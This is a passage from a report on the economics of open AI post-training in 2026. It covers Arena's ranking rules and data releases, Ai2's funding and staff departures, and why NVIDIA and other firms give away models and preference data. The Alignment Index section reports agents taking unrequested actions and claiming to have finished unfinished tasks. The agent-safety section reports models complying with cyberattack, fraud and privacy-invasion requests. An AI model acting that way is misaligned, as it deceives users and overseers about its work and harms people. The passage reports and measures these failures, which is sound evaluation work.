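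| Cap private versions, for example at three at a time | No fixed cap; Arena's capacity sets the limit |
| Retire open and closed models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Choose the contests that most reduce uncertainty | Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments for users' experience and the integrity of the ranking |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena adopted the last recommendation in June 2025. In September 2025 it added a rule that was not among the recommendations: if a developer tests a model anonymously and later releases it, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This addresses lucky scores from private testing, but some developers can still test more versions than others. In its reply, Arena had promised to wait for 2,000 new votes when a developer had tested more than ten versions. The adopted rule applies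 however many versions were tested, but it doesn't specify how many votes are needed.

A developer that wants a score before release must also confirm in writing that the model it submits is identical to the one it will sell, and Arena removes the model if they turn out to differ. The policy guarantees that at least 20% of the contests visitors vote on involve only public models, so Arena can use up to 80% to test unreleased ones.

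### What Arena still publishes

Arena's individual releases of conversations have grown, but they make up a far smaller share of what it collects than they once did. In July 2023, when the site had collected about 53,000 votes, LMSYS released 33,000 conversations with votes. It presented them as an alternative to private data such as Llama 2's, on which Meta had spent an estimated $8 million. A set of 100,000 followed. In July 2025, after the project had become a company, LMArena (2025) released arena-human-preference-140k, with about 140,000 conversations from that April to July. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* lists 128,287 comparisons of 53 models, under a Creative Commons licence that allows commercial use with credit.

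That dataset equals less than 0.2% of the votes Arena had collected by June 2026. It remains useful to open projects, and NVIDIA has used Arena data for its Nemotron models, but it predates most of the models people now use. Arena's more recent announcements mostly concern datasets of scores. One records the ranking's results over time and each model's licence. Arena used it to show that more than half the models on its text ranking have some form of open licence. Researchers can use such scores to study trends, but not to train a reward model.

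The company has also dropped a promise to share all the votes behind its public ranking. In mid-2025 LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* said the company would share them from 1 July, with the models' names, so that others could reproduce the ranking. By April 2026 the policy, then titled *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), said only that Arena releases "a fraction of the data", and the October version keeps that wording. Both versions still state that anyone can audit the ranking. Outsiders can check the method on a sample because the code is open, but they need all the votes to recalculate the published scores.

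### The Alignment Index

On 8 October 2026, the day it announced its latest funding, Arena launched the Alignment Index, which ranks models by how they behaved as agents in real sessions with users. The index tracks failures such as taking actions the user didn't ask for, misattributing statements or facts, and claiming to have finished an unfinished task, which Arena calls deceptive completion. In the first results, several OpenAI models ranked near the top, Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth and Claude Fable ninth, according to IT之家. OpenAI is one of Arena's customers, so its strong showing makes independent checks more valuable, though it isn't evidence of favouritism.

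Those checks are harder than for votes, because someone has to define what counts as an unauthorised action and then find every case in the records, whereas in the original ranking the visitor decides which answer wins. Arena's general ranking of agents, launched in June 2026, shows how much depends on such definitions. One of its measures rewarded models for fixing a mistake after a user corrected them, so a model that made no mistakes earned no credit. Arena rewrote that measure in September. In October it replaced its rules for detecting failed computer commands with a language model as judge, and many models changed places.

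Arena explained both changes publicly and said it would add the recalculated scores to its public datasets. Outsiders can use such scores to track changes in a ranking. To check whether a particular agent deceived its user, they would need the session record and the instructions for classifying it. Many sessions contain users' files and plans, so Arena also has privacy reasons not to release them all. It could instead give outside researchers a sample to classify and publish how often they agree.

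Arena used a more controlled method for its first ranking of agent safety, which it published on 3 December 2026. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 described it in *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026). From 180,000 real conversations, Arena picked 735 requests that a model should refuse, involving cyberattacks, fraud or invasion of privacy. It gave each request five times to 15 open-weight models in an environment cut off from the internet, and other models graded the results.

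The models complied in about 15% of runs on average, ranging from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, to 44.2% for M3.1 Flash, from the Chinese company MiniMax. Over five attempts, M3.1 Flash complied at least once with 68.3% of the requests. If it had been equally likely to comply on every attempt, whatever the request, the figure would have been about 95%, so it must have refused some requests fairly consistently. Agents that began by using a tool complied 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for those that replied in words first. Arena calls this ranking a preview and plans to run the same test on closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, some of which are made by its customers.

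## How philanthropy and public grants fund the Allen Institute for AI

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) gives away its models, data and code, so donors and public agencies pay for most of its work. Arena, by contrast, can charge the companies whose models it ranks.

Ai2 has about 200 employees, but it plays an unusually large role in open post-training. It released Tülu 3, the Olmo models and RewardBench with the data and code behind them. For Tülu 3, Ai2 published the training datasets, the software for each stage of tuning and the code that produced the test results, so a university group can change one part of the process and repeat the rest.

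Nathan Lambert, who led post-training for the Olmo models until 2026, calls Ai2's best work "research infrastructure" in *Farewell Ai2*, a post in his newsletter, Interconnects. He recalls visiting a leading university where many graduate students told him they were building on Olmo. They benefit from Ai2's experiments as well as its finished models. According to Ai2's *Open by design* (2026), exploratory work sometimes takes 82% of the effort of training a model. At that rate, a company would spend $8.2 million of a $10 million computing budget on experiments that outsiders usually don't see.

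### Paul Allen's money

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen founded the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in 2014 and paid for it through Vulcan Inc., the company that managed his investments and philanthropy. After he died in 2018, his estate took over the funding. Ai2's main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation set up under Allen's instructions, according to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site. The Fund launched publicly in August 2025 and supports work on AI, bioscience and the environment.

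The Fund could afford to support Ai2 for a long time, although Ai2 has to compete with the Fund's other interests. US tax law generally requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets each year, which would be $155 million for a foundation of this size. Two undated job adverts give a rough idea of Ai2's salaries. *Young Investigator, Open Language Models for Biology* offers a postdoctoral researcher $159,650, and *Lead Partnerships Manager, Development and Innovation* offers a base salary of $166,000 to $250,000. If 200 employees earn $180,000 on average, salaries come to $36 million a year before benefits, bonuses and computing.

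One of those is a new biological design programme, which the Fund supports at the Allen Institute (a separate bioscience organisation that Paul Allen also founded) and two partner institutions. The three institutions plan to release open models and datasets, according to the Allen Institute's *New AI BioDesign accelerator combines experimental biology and artificial intelligence*. The Fund is still building its own organisation. In September 2026, it named Jane Dietze of Brown University as its first chief investment officer (Bishop, 2026, *Tech Moves*).

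Ai2 has looked for money elsewhere for years. Apple bought the Ai2 spinout Xnor.ai in 2020 for an estimated $200 million. By 2023, Ai2 was earning more from its startup incubator, which had raised a $30 million investment fund, GeekWire reported. Google has since agreed to give Ai2 about $5 million and $1.8 million in cloud credits to turn a Google weather model into an open tool for projecting climate change (Bishop, 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google to turn AI weather model*). Ai2 will release the model's training code. The Google funding does not cover collecting preference pairs or maintaining RewardBench.

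### What OMAI pays for

Ai2's largest outside award is for Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI), a five-year project announced in August 2025. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) committed $75 million and NVIDIA $77 million, a combined average of about $30 million a year.

The NSF's share is a financial award under a cooperative agreement, which is like a grant but gives the agency a larger role in the project. It comes from a programme for research infrastructure that costs too much for an ordinary grant but is smaller than a national facility. NVIDIA's share is at least partly equipment. GeekWire reported that NVIDIA would supply its HGX B300 computing systems and the software to run them, and described the whole $152 million as funding and infrastructure. The NSF announcement gives only a total for NVIDIA's contribution, and Ai2 calls it an "investment".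 None of these accounts divides NVIDIA's $77 million between cash and equipment.

The division between cash and equipment matters because Ai2 can't use donated equipment to pay salaries. The equipment's dollar value also depends on the prices NVIDIA sets. The cash may not pay for much of Ai2's payroll either, because Ai2 said it would spend the funding mainly on computing power, and the project also supports research teams at four universities. Ai2 therefore still needs the Fund or another donor to pay many of its staff.

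In return, Ai2 must build a set of fully open multimodal models, which handle images and other kinds of data as well as text. It will train them on scientific papers and data so that researchers can use them to analyse results, write code and find connections between studies. The NSF named new materials and protein function as early applications, along with work on the weaknesses of language models. The project must also train people to use AI in research. Ai2 expected to release the first major model about 18 months into the project, around February 2027.

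The deliverables that the NSF announced for OMAI do not include preference datasets or reward models. A model that answers scientists' questions will still need post-training, and Ai2 normally publishes its post-training data. OMAI may therefore produce preference data as a by-product, but it could meet its stated goals without releasing a general-purpose preference dataset.

The project's main computing cluster came online in May 2026. GeekWire reported that it is outside Austin, Texas, and uses NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra chips. According to Ai2, the hardware company Supermicro was to supply the machines. Cirrascale Cloud Services manages the cluster, which Ai2 uses for large training runs and smaller experiments.

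Ai2 had already credited several results to OMAI by then. Molmo 2, an 8-billion-parameter model that can interpret video, beat the original 72-billion-parameter Molmo on important tests. Olmo Hybrid, a language model with a new architecture, in some cases needed about half the training data to match earlier models. The project's page, *NSF OMAI*, also lists Olmo 3 among its news. Olmo 3 came out three months after the award was announced, so the award can have paid for only a small part of it.

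### The departures of 2026

On 12 March 2026 Ai2 announced that its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, was leaving after more than two and a half years. Board chair Bill Hilf told GeekWire that they had discussed the change for about six months. Farhadi wanted to work on the largest AI models, for which companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing. "The cost to do extreme-scale open model research is extraordinary," Hilf said. He said the board had to consider whether trying to keep up was the best use of philanthropic money.

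Hilf also said that Ai2 would continue to develop Olmo, that all its 2026 programmes were fully funded and that its OMAI commitments would not change. Peter Clark, a founding member of Ai2, became interim chief executive, as he had after the first chief executive left in 2022. The board began looking for a permanent successor with scientific depth and experience running a nonprofit.

Later in March, GeekWire reported that Microsoft was hiring Farhadi and two other senior researchers: Hanna Hajishirzi, who had co-led the Olmo project, and Ranjay Krishna, who had led the development of Molmo. Ai2's former chief operating officer, Sophie Lebrecht, went with them. They were to join the Superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI. The three researchers kept their professorships at the University of Washington, and OMAI's page still lists Hajishirzi as the university's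 co-principal investigator. Clark acknowledged the departures and said a broad, experienced team would carry on the work.

GeekWire also reported a possible financial reason for the departures. Unnamed people with knowledge of the situation said that the Fund was replacing its overall annual support for Ai2 with proposal-based funding, which they expected to favour practical uses of AI over open-source foundation models. In the response GeekWire quoted, a spokesperson for the Fund neither confirmed nor denied this change, but said that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same" and that the Fund was still developing its broader programme strategies.

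Hilf's explanation and the unnamed people's account can both be true. A researcher who wants to train very large models has reason to leave if the institute can't afford them, and more reason if its main donor would rather pay for something else. But nobody has publicly shown that the Fund rejected a proposal for Olmo. GeekWire's sources also said Ai2's 2026 programmes were fully funded, so any change in the Fund's priorities would affect later years more than work already planned.

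A move from general annual funding to project proposals could particularly hurt work on preference data and evaluation suites. With general funding, Ai2's managers can pay someone to fix a test or relabel a dataset whenever necessary. Applicants for project money have to describe a result in advance, and it is harder to win funding for something useful to other researchers than for a tool for monitoring forests or studying Alzheimer's disease. Ai2 can still include some general research in an applied project. For example, its planned CellOLMo model will combine an open language model with data from brain cells, and Ai2 intends to release the code, data and weights.

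Lambert had left by early June 2026. In his farewell post, he wrote that changes were clearly coming after Olmo 3 and that he never got another big post-training project started. He did not blame the Fund, and said that colleagues had done great work that spring and that Ai2 still had plenty of resources for important research. He admitted that his team had responded too slowly to reasoning models in 2025, even though it had worked on similar methods for Tülu 3. Ai2 was therefore already behind on some methods before the departures and the reported change in funding.

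### What Ai2 has released since

Clark said in May that Ai2 remained committed to open models and long-term research, alongside applied work in science and the environment. Clark was still interim chief executive after August, according to AI Engineer's *Allen Institute for AI (Ai2); Interconnects.ai*. Noah Smith, a University of Washington professor and senior research director at Ai2, leads OMAI. Iz Beltagy, a member of the original Olmo team, had returned by May as the team's research lead.

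The departures raised doubts about whether Ai2 would keep training Olmo from scratch or start from other developers' models, which is much cheaper. If it did the latter, Ai2 would not have the original pretraining data to publish, and researchers who study how training data affects model behaviour would lose a resource. In May, Beltagy listed larger pretraining runs among the team's plans, and Ai2's releases that autumn included new work on pretraining.

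| Release | Date in 2026 | What Ai2 published | New preference dataset? | General post-training recipe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-core 3 | October | Software for training large mixture-of-experts models | No | No |
| Olmicro | 30 November | Five small language models with checkpoints, code and logs | None announced | No |
| DR Tulu 2 | 1 December | A research agent, its training software and simulated search environments | None announced | No, a recipe for research tasks |

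Olmo-core 3, which Ai2 describes as a redesigned and fully open training system, is software for training mixture-of-experts models. These models use only some of their parameters for each token, so they need less computing than their size suggests. Most of the largest open-weight models have this design. The software suggests that Ai2 wants to train larger models, but it would still need a way to pay for the computing time.

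The Olmicro models are much smaller, with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. They share an architecture and a training recipe, so researchers can study how abilities develop as models grow. Ai2 saved checkpoints throughout training, and anyone can continue training from one with a different recipe. A group could, for example, train several checkpoints on the same preference pairs to see whether the effect depends on how much pretraining each checkpoint had. Such experiments take little compute, but the results may not hold for models hundreds of times larger.

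DR Tulu 2 contributes the most to post-training. It is a 4-billion-parameter agent that searches for documents, reads them and writes a report. Developers usually train such agents by reinforcement learning on the live web, where one attempt can involve more than 100 searches and a training run can involve about 10 million. They have to pay a commercial search service for these searches and wait for the results.

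Ai2 replaced the live web with simulated environments. Researchers supply a collection of documents and a few examples, such as questions or facts. A program called DR-Anything then builds a local search engine and writes training questions with criteria for grading the answers. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* reports that the search fees for an experiment fell from $4,548 on the live web to $17.52 in simulation, and that the average time an attempt spent waiting for searches fell from 186 seconds to 0.8.

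The resulting agent beat the previous best score for open research agents on nine of ten tests. It averaged 9.7 points more than Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch and over eight points more than an agent built on a 120-billion-parameter NVIDIA model. Ai2 published the weights, training software and environments. The data consists of questions and grading criteria for research tasks, so it doesn't replace preference pairs on matters of taste.

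None of these three releases is therefore a new preference dataset or a recipe for a general assistant. Neither appears in the monthly headlines from April to November 2026 in Ai2's *Newsletter archive*, which cover a web agent, robotics, partnerships and climate models. Ai2 may have released smaller datasets without a headline, but a successor to Tülu 3 would probably have had one.

Olmo 3, released in November 2025, is still the institute's most recent full training recipe. Its developers trained several branches from the base model. One became an ordinary assistant and another a model that reasons at length, both through instruction tuning, direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning. A third went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, so researchers can study that step alone. Ai2 published the model and data from each stage, and its May 2026 post about OMAI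 still used Olmo 3 as the example of a complete training process.

### How far behind open recipes are

Lambert wrote in his farewell post that fully open post-training recipes were "about as far behind as they ever have been & falling further behind". He based this on how quickly open and closed labs were releasing work and on the new training methods they were using. He gave no measure of the gap.

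Lambert has professional and financial interests in the subject. He now runs Trillium Labs, a nonprofit that works on open post-training and would benefit if donors thought the field was short of money. According to his disclosures in Interconnects' *Breaking down the latest AI news with real-world frontier model experience*, he has also been a paid adviser since June 2026 to Arcee AI, which develops open-weight models, and Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for AI companies. Both could gain from more spending on post-training. But his statement also reflects badly on his own work, since he had led post-training at the best-known fully open laboratory.

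In a lecture that November, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) argued that complete post-training at the frontier is rapidly becoming too expensive for most groups, as pretraining had by early 2023. He cited estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training, including reinforcement learning, rose from 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing use in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pretraining fell from 67% to 7%.

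Part of the increase comes from longer tasks. In one day of a Microsoft training run, the median attempt took two minutes for an instruction-following problem, and 93 minutes and 249 turns for a software engineering problem. If a model needs 500 rounds of these longer attempts, and each round has to finish before the next begins, the run takes about 32 days. Developers can overlap the rounds, but they then need more chips running at once.

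Training recipes have also become more complicated. InstructGPT's, in 2022, had three stages. Several leading developers now train a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics or software, and then combine the specialists' skills in one model. In multi-teacher on-policy distillation, the final model writes its own answers and is trained at each step towards the words that the specialist for that field would have chosen. This corrects the mistakes the final model actually makes, which copying finished answers would not do, but the developers have to train all the specialists first.

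Lambert lists DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra among the models trained this way. Other models are trained differently, such as the Chinese model GLM-5, which goes through reinforcement learning for reasoning, then for agentic tasks, then for general use, according to Interconnects. Researchers can read about many of these methods, and NVIDIA has published Ultra's recipes, but a university group can't afford to repeat the work on a model that large. Tülu 3 was more useful to such groups because its smallest version had only 8 billion parameters and came with all its training data.

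This evidence supports the second half of Lambert's statement better than the first. Commercial recipes changed a great deal in the year after Olmo 3, and Ai2 didn't release a new general recipe, so the gap has very probably grown. It is harder to say whether the gap is as wide as it has ever been, because open developers had hardly any tested recipe for preference tuning at the start of 2023. Tülu 2, the first openly documented success with direct preference optimization at 70 billion parameters, came only that November. The claim also fits general assistants better than specialised agents, since DR Tulu 2, which is small and fully open, beat much larger open competitors at its own task.

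Some of the missing work needs researchers' attention more than money. *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* (Lambert, 2026) lists questions that published research has neglected. One is character training, which shapes a model's personality, and its effects on safety and trust. Another is how to build open environments for reinforcement learning, which Ai2 has begun to do for research tasks. A small group can study character training on an existing open model with a modest set of preference pairs, but repeating a frontier recipe from start to finish requires a budget closer to OMAI's. OMAI's first major model, due around February 2027, could give Ai2 a reason to publish its next general recipe.

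## Why companies give preference data and reward models away

NVIDIA supplies equipment to Ai2 through OMAI and also runs its own large open-model programme, Nemotron. Unlike Ai2's donors, NVIDIA expects to earn its money back. A free release can raise demand for a company's other products, help its engineers learn what their hardware must do, attract staff, build a reputation, set a technical standard or lead users to a paid service. These reasons better explain why companies release models than why they release the preference data behind them, which most companies keep private.

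### Free models and paid chips

Two products are complements if a lower price for one raises demand for the other, as with printers and ink. Anyone who downloads a free model needs chips to run it. NVIDIA earned $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion revenue from data centres in the quarter it reported in November 2026. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, argued in August that free AI raises demand for chips, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Unveils New Open-Source AI Model* (2026).

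Preference data costs NVIDIA very little relative to its revenue. At the $10 a pair estimated earlier for careful human labels, the 40,476 pairs in HelpSteer3 would cost about $405,000, or 28 seconds of revenue. Specialist labels cost more, but even at ten times that price the dataset would cost less than five minutes' revenue, so a tiny increase in chip sales would pay for it.

Closed models also run on NVIDIA's chips, so the company needs a further reason to favour open ones. *Open-source AI without Jensen* (Lambert, 2026) attributes this preference to NVIDIA's dependence on a few very large customers, who could develop their own chips and reduce its profits. Open models help many smaller companies build AI products, and few of those companies could design a chip. *Nvidia to buy AI platform Hugging Face for nearly $13B* (Cirrone, 2026) also describes competition from major customers as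 the background to NVIDIA's support for open AI.

The chip shortage weakens the argument in the short run. If NVIDIA can sell every chip it makes, extra demand won't increase the number sold until production grows. Lambert adds that scarce computing power keeps open models expensive to run, even though the weights are free. The strategy therefore depends on open models still being widely used several years from now.

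### Learning what the hardware must do

Bryan Catanzaro, who leads applied deep learning research at NVIDIA, says the company releases its Nemotron models as "a business decision", not out of charity. He put chip design first among the reasons when he spoke to Lambert in Interconnects' *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro*. NVIDIA has to decide which calculations its future chips should speed up, he said, and that depends on how precisely models store numbers and how they divide work among their parts. Customers such as Meta can't tell NVIDIA everything they know, because they spent heavily to learn it and keep it secret.

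One result is that NVIDIA pretrained its larger Nemotron models using numbers with about four bits each, because its Blackwell chips would have fast hardware for that format, according to ByteByteGo's *How NVIDIA Builds Open Models for the Age of AI*. Most developers train with more precise numbers and compress the model afterwards, which loses some accuracy. Training models also helps NVIDIA design storage and networks, the company's Kari Briski told Big Technology.

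This is a good reason to build models, but a weaker one to give them away. Google also designs chips alongside its own models, but it keeps Gemini's weights private. According to ByteByteGo, Catanzaro's reason for releasing models is that developers can easily fool themselves about a model nobody else uses. Outside users find faults and keep NVIDIA's researchers in touch with the field. Open preference data can bring similar feedback. For example, Skywork included HelpSteer2 in the data for its 2024 reward models, so NVIDIA could see how its labels worked in a competitor's recipe.

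### What the Nemotron programme publishes

Catanzaro defines Nemotron as NVIDIA's models, datasets, algorithms and methods together. According to Turing Post, NVIDIA had released 25 trillion tokens of pretraining data as part of Nemotron by March 2026. Turing Post also counted the post-training material in the table.

| Material | What NVIDIA publishes | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Nemotron 3 Nano, Super and Ultra | OpenMDW 1.1 |
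| Human preferences | HelpSteer series | Creative Commons, with credit to NVIDIA |
| Reward models | Nemotron GenRM series | Varies; the 2026 model allows commercial use |
| Other post-training data | 40 million examples and 37 reinforcement-learning datasets | Varies by dataset |
| Reinforcement-learning environments | 21 environments and records of 1.2 million attempts | Varies |
| Training code | NeMo RL, NeMo Gym and Megatron Core | Mostly Apache 2.0 |

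NeMo RL runs preference tuning and reinforcement learning, and NeMo Gym supplies tasks for training models. A university group can therefore get the preference pairs, a reward model and the training software from one company.

Human preferences make up a very small part of NVIDIA's programme. HelpSteer3 has about one preference pair for every thousand other post-training examples, and language models wrote much of the rest. Catanzaro told ByteByteGo that the main obstacle to better models is the limited variety of environments in which they train, so NVIDIA has more reason to invest in new tasks than in new human labels. In November 2026, for instance, it released a chemistry dataset and post-training recipes for scientific agents.

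NVIDIA's licences have become simpler. The company used to write its own, and an earlier version ended users' rights if they removed a model's safety guardrails without a suitable replacement. This was awkward for safety researchers, who sometimes remove guardrails on purpose. For Nemotron 3, NVIDIA adopted OpenMDW, a permissive licence from the Linux Foundation that can cover a model's weights, code, data and documentation together. Hugging Face's *Nemotron's Open Secret* explains that the datasets can still have separate terms, so users have to check each one.

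NVIDIA's open-source page lists weights, data, recipe and evaluations for Nemotron 3. However, in the model's white paper, NVIDIA promised only the data it has the right to redistribute, which excludes anything a supplier's contract or another developer's terms prevent it from sharing.

Even so, few companies publish as much. Lambert told Catanzaro that he consults NVIDIA's post-training data whenever his team revises its recipe, and that any company releasing pretraining data takes a legal risk. Catanzaro agreed that openness takes courage and said NVIDIA had been "a little gun-shy" before 2025. He explained that NVIDIA can accept that risk because its income depends on computing systems, not on a model as at many AI companies, so a rival that copies Nemotron takes little business from it.

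The recipes may reduce some customers' need for chips. Catanzaro estimates that building the final model takes less than a third of the computing in an AI project, and that experiments and synthetic data take most of the rest. A group that reuses NVIDIA's results can skip some of those experiments. NVIDIA is betting that total demand for chips will still rise because this saving will persuade enough new groups to train models.

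### The Nemotron Coalition

NVIDIA announced the Nemotron Coalition at its GTC conference in March 2026, with eight partner companies. Members contribute data, evaluation methods, research and staff time, according to ITPro's *Nvidia targets open source interoperability with new model coalitions, agentic frameworks*. Turing Post inferred part of the division of labour described below.

| Company | Likely contribution |
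|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Computing, and joint leadership of training |
| Mistral AI | Joint development of the base model |
| Cursor | Evaluation data, and requirements from programmers' daily work |
| LangChain | Knowledge of agents, tools and long tasks |
| Perplexity | Experience of running models for large numbers of users |
| Reflection AI | Reinforcement learning and reasoning |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Data, evaluation and research |
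| Sarvam AI | Local languages and voice |
| Black Forest Labs | Images and video |

The coalition works through projects, each with its own partners, goals and licence. In the first, NVIDIA and Mistral train a base model on NVIDIA's cloud service, and the Nemotron 4 models will build on that model. Projects on post-training come later and involve more partners. NVIDIA has since added Prime Intellect, Nous Research, H Company and NAVER Cloud to its list of members.

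Coalition members get a shared base model that few of them could afford alone. NVIDIA gets information that customers usually keep private, such as which tasks matter to Cursor's programmers and where current models fail. NVIDIA also keeps most of the control. Turing Post describes the coalition as "open in output and centralized in coordination" and finds no sign that members help govern it.

NVIDIA promised to share the base model with the public, but it didn't promise to release everything members contribute. Cursor's evaluation data, for example, could help NVIDIA improve Nemotron 4 without becoming an open test. The coalition may therefore produce better free models while adding much less to the public supply of preference data and evaluation suites.

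### Recruiting and reputation

Catanzaro calls everyone at NVIDIA a "volunteer", because AI researchers can easily change jobs. More than 500 technical staff work on Nemotron, and the chance to publish may help to attract and keep them. But Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, thinks most of the best people work at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. In a podcast that Lambert quotes, he said American developers of open models lack talent more than money. Ai2 published complete recipes and still lost senior researchers to Microsoft, which also suggests that openness isn't always enough to keep people.

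Free tools may bring in researchers over a longer period. In 2006 NVIDIA's chief scientist visited Berkeley to promote CUDA, the company's new software for programming its chips. Catanzaro, then a graduate student, rewrote part of his machine-learning project in about fifteen minutes, and it ran about 200 times faster than his ordinary code. He later joined NVIDIA. The creators of AlexNet, the image-recognition system that started the boom in deep learning, also wrote their program for NVIDIA's chips. These successes were picked with hindsight, but one success like AlexNet could cover the cost of many free tools that failed.

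Skywork is a better example of a company gaining reputation from free releases, since its reward models made a fairly small developer well known among researchers. Its parent, Kunlun Tech, may gain customers or staff from that attention, though nobody has published figures showing this. However, Wang doubted Skywork's scores because it kept its newer training data secret, so a company may earn less credit if it releases a reward model without the data.

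### How Hugging Face sets standards

Hugging Face hosts most of the open preference datasets and reward models discussed so far. According to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), more than 18 million people use the site, which holds over 3 million models and 500,000 datasets. Public hosting is free, and the company earns money from subscriptions, business services and computing.

Hugging Face's main contribution to post-training code is TRL, a free library for instruction tuning, reward-model training, direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning. In TRL's format, each preference pair has a prompt, a "chosen" answer and a "rejected" answer. Many datasets use those column names, so a researcher can often swap one dataset for another by changing one line of code. This brings users back to Hugging Face, where the compatible data and models are.

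A company that wants people to use its labelling tool gains from repairing public data, because the repair demonstrates the tool. Argilla, a Spanish startup that made free software for labelling and checking data, did this with UltraFeedback, the dataset graded by GPT-4. Its staff noticed that some answers had the top score of 10 although GPT-4's written comments on them were harshly critical. The scores were wrong, and developers had already trained models on them. Argilla published a cleaned version, which many open projects adopted. Hugging Face bought Argilla in 2024.

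NVIDIA agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion in September 2026. *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the price at about 86 times Hugging Face's revenue of roughly $150 million a year. NVIDIA is clearly paying for more than current sales. Developers choose their models and tools on Hugging Face, so its owner could influence which chips they use.

Huang promised that Hugging Face would stay open to every model developer and to competing chips and clouds. NVIDIA has reason to keep that promise, because developers would leave a site that worked well only with its products. It could still favour its own chips in less obvious ways, for instance by giving them the first or best-tested version of each new feature in TRL. Moving the datasets elsewhere would be technically easy. HelpSteer3, for example, has only about 240 million characters of text,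 which fits on a memory stick. Moving the community and all the programs that automatically download files from the site would be much harder.

### Drawing users to paid services

Some newer American companies give away code to attract customers for their training services. Prime Intellect rents out chips and runs training for customers. It publishes its INTELLECT models, its reinforcement-learning software and a collection of environments that outsiders can use and add to. Each new environment gives customers another reason to rent chips from Prime Intellect, although they can also take the free code to a competitor.

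Thinking Machines Lab sells Tinker, a service that trains open models on the company's own computers. Its free Tinker Cookbook includes a complete example of preference tuning, from instruction tuning through a reward model to reinforcement learning, and users who follow it pay for the computing. The company also releases model weights. Lambert calls its Inkling 2 Small the best Western open-weight model in a while, though far behind China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access to Open Source* (Delgado, 2026) lists a smaller version, Inkling 2 Mini, among the new models that NVIDIA promotes for its desktops and laptops.

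Arcee AI gives away the weights of its Trinity models and sells hosting and custom models to businesses. Amazon sells cloud computing and its own AI chips, so it has much the same reason as NVIDIA to want free models. It released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026 as an American alternative to Chinese models, as The Rundown AI reported in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*. Arena attracts users by letting them use models for free, and sells developers an analysis of the users' votes.

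### What each company releases

The table compares the companies' best-known releases for general post-training. A dash means that the company has no prominent release of that kind.

| Company | Weights | Preference data | Reward model | Training code | What it sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Nemotron | HelpSteer, labelled by people | Nemotron GenRM | NeMo RL, Megatron Core | Chips and computing systems |
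| Skywork | Skywork models | 80,000 pairs in 2024; later set private | Skywork-Reward-V2 | Code for some reasoning models | AI products |
| Alibaba | Qwen | – | WorldPM-72B | SWIFT | Cloud computing |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek models | – | – | Parts of its infrastructure | Paid access to its models |
| Hugging Face | SmolLM | Cleaned and AI-labelled sets | – | TRL | Subscriptions and computing |
| Arcee AI | Trinity | – | – | Tools for merging and distilling models | Hosting and custom models |
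| Prime Intellect | INTELLECT | – | – | prime-rl | Computing and training |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling | – | – | Tinker Cookbook | Training service |
| Amazon | Ergo | – | – | Recipes for its cloud | Cloud computing and chips |

All nine companies release weights, but only NVIDIA has published a large new set of human preferences. Alibaba and Amazon also profit from demand for computing, yet their open releases are mostly weights and code, so what a company sells doesn't fully explain what it releases. NVIDIA's interest in other people's research also seems to matter, as does the willingness of managers such as Catanzaro to argue for it.

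Lambert's wider list of 2025 reasoning models shows a similar gap. Of the 24 reports with open weights, 14 came without most of the training data. The list doesn't count preference pairs separately, but developers probably publish human preference data even less often.

### Why preference data may be worth more to keep

Releasing a model's weights gives a competitor one finished model, which newer models may overtake within months. Preference data can help the competitor train its next model too, from a different base model and with a different method. The prompts also show what the company's customers ask for, and the labels show which answers the company considers good.

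Good labels also cost far more than the training run that uses them. Skywork shared its 2024 set, which it selected mostly from public datasets, but kept private the much larger and more carefully checked set it used to train its newer reward models. Cost may not be the only reason, because that data came from many sources with different terms.

Meta made a similar choice in 2023 when it released the weights of Llama 2 but kept more than a million human comparisons private. It later funded and published Community Alignment, a dataset from a separate research project. A company can share preference data made for research and still withhold the data behind its products.

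Publishing preference data also exposes a company to risks that it avoids by releasing only weights. Outsiders can search the data for private information, copyrighted text, answers copied from a competitor's model and questions from public tests. The company gains few customers in return, because a dataset doesn't lead users to a paid service as directly as a model does.

However, a company that releases its reward model gives away part of the value of its preference data, even if it withholds the data itself. Suppose a developer uses an open 8-billion-parameter reward model to label a million new pairs, with 1,000 tokens in each answer. Scoring takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so an H100 running at 40% of peak speed would finish in about 22 hours, for $67. The new labels would reproduce much of the original labellers' judgement, including its errors. They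 would not include the original prompts or show how often labellers disagreed. Researchers need those records to find out why a reward model has a bias.

### Huang's resignation

According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately*, Huang resigned as NVIDIA's president, chief executive and director on 12 November 2026, and Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive.

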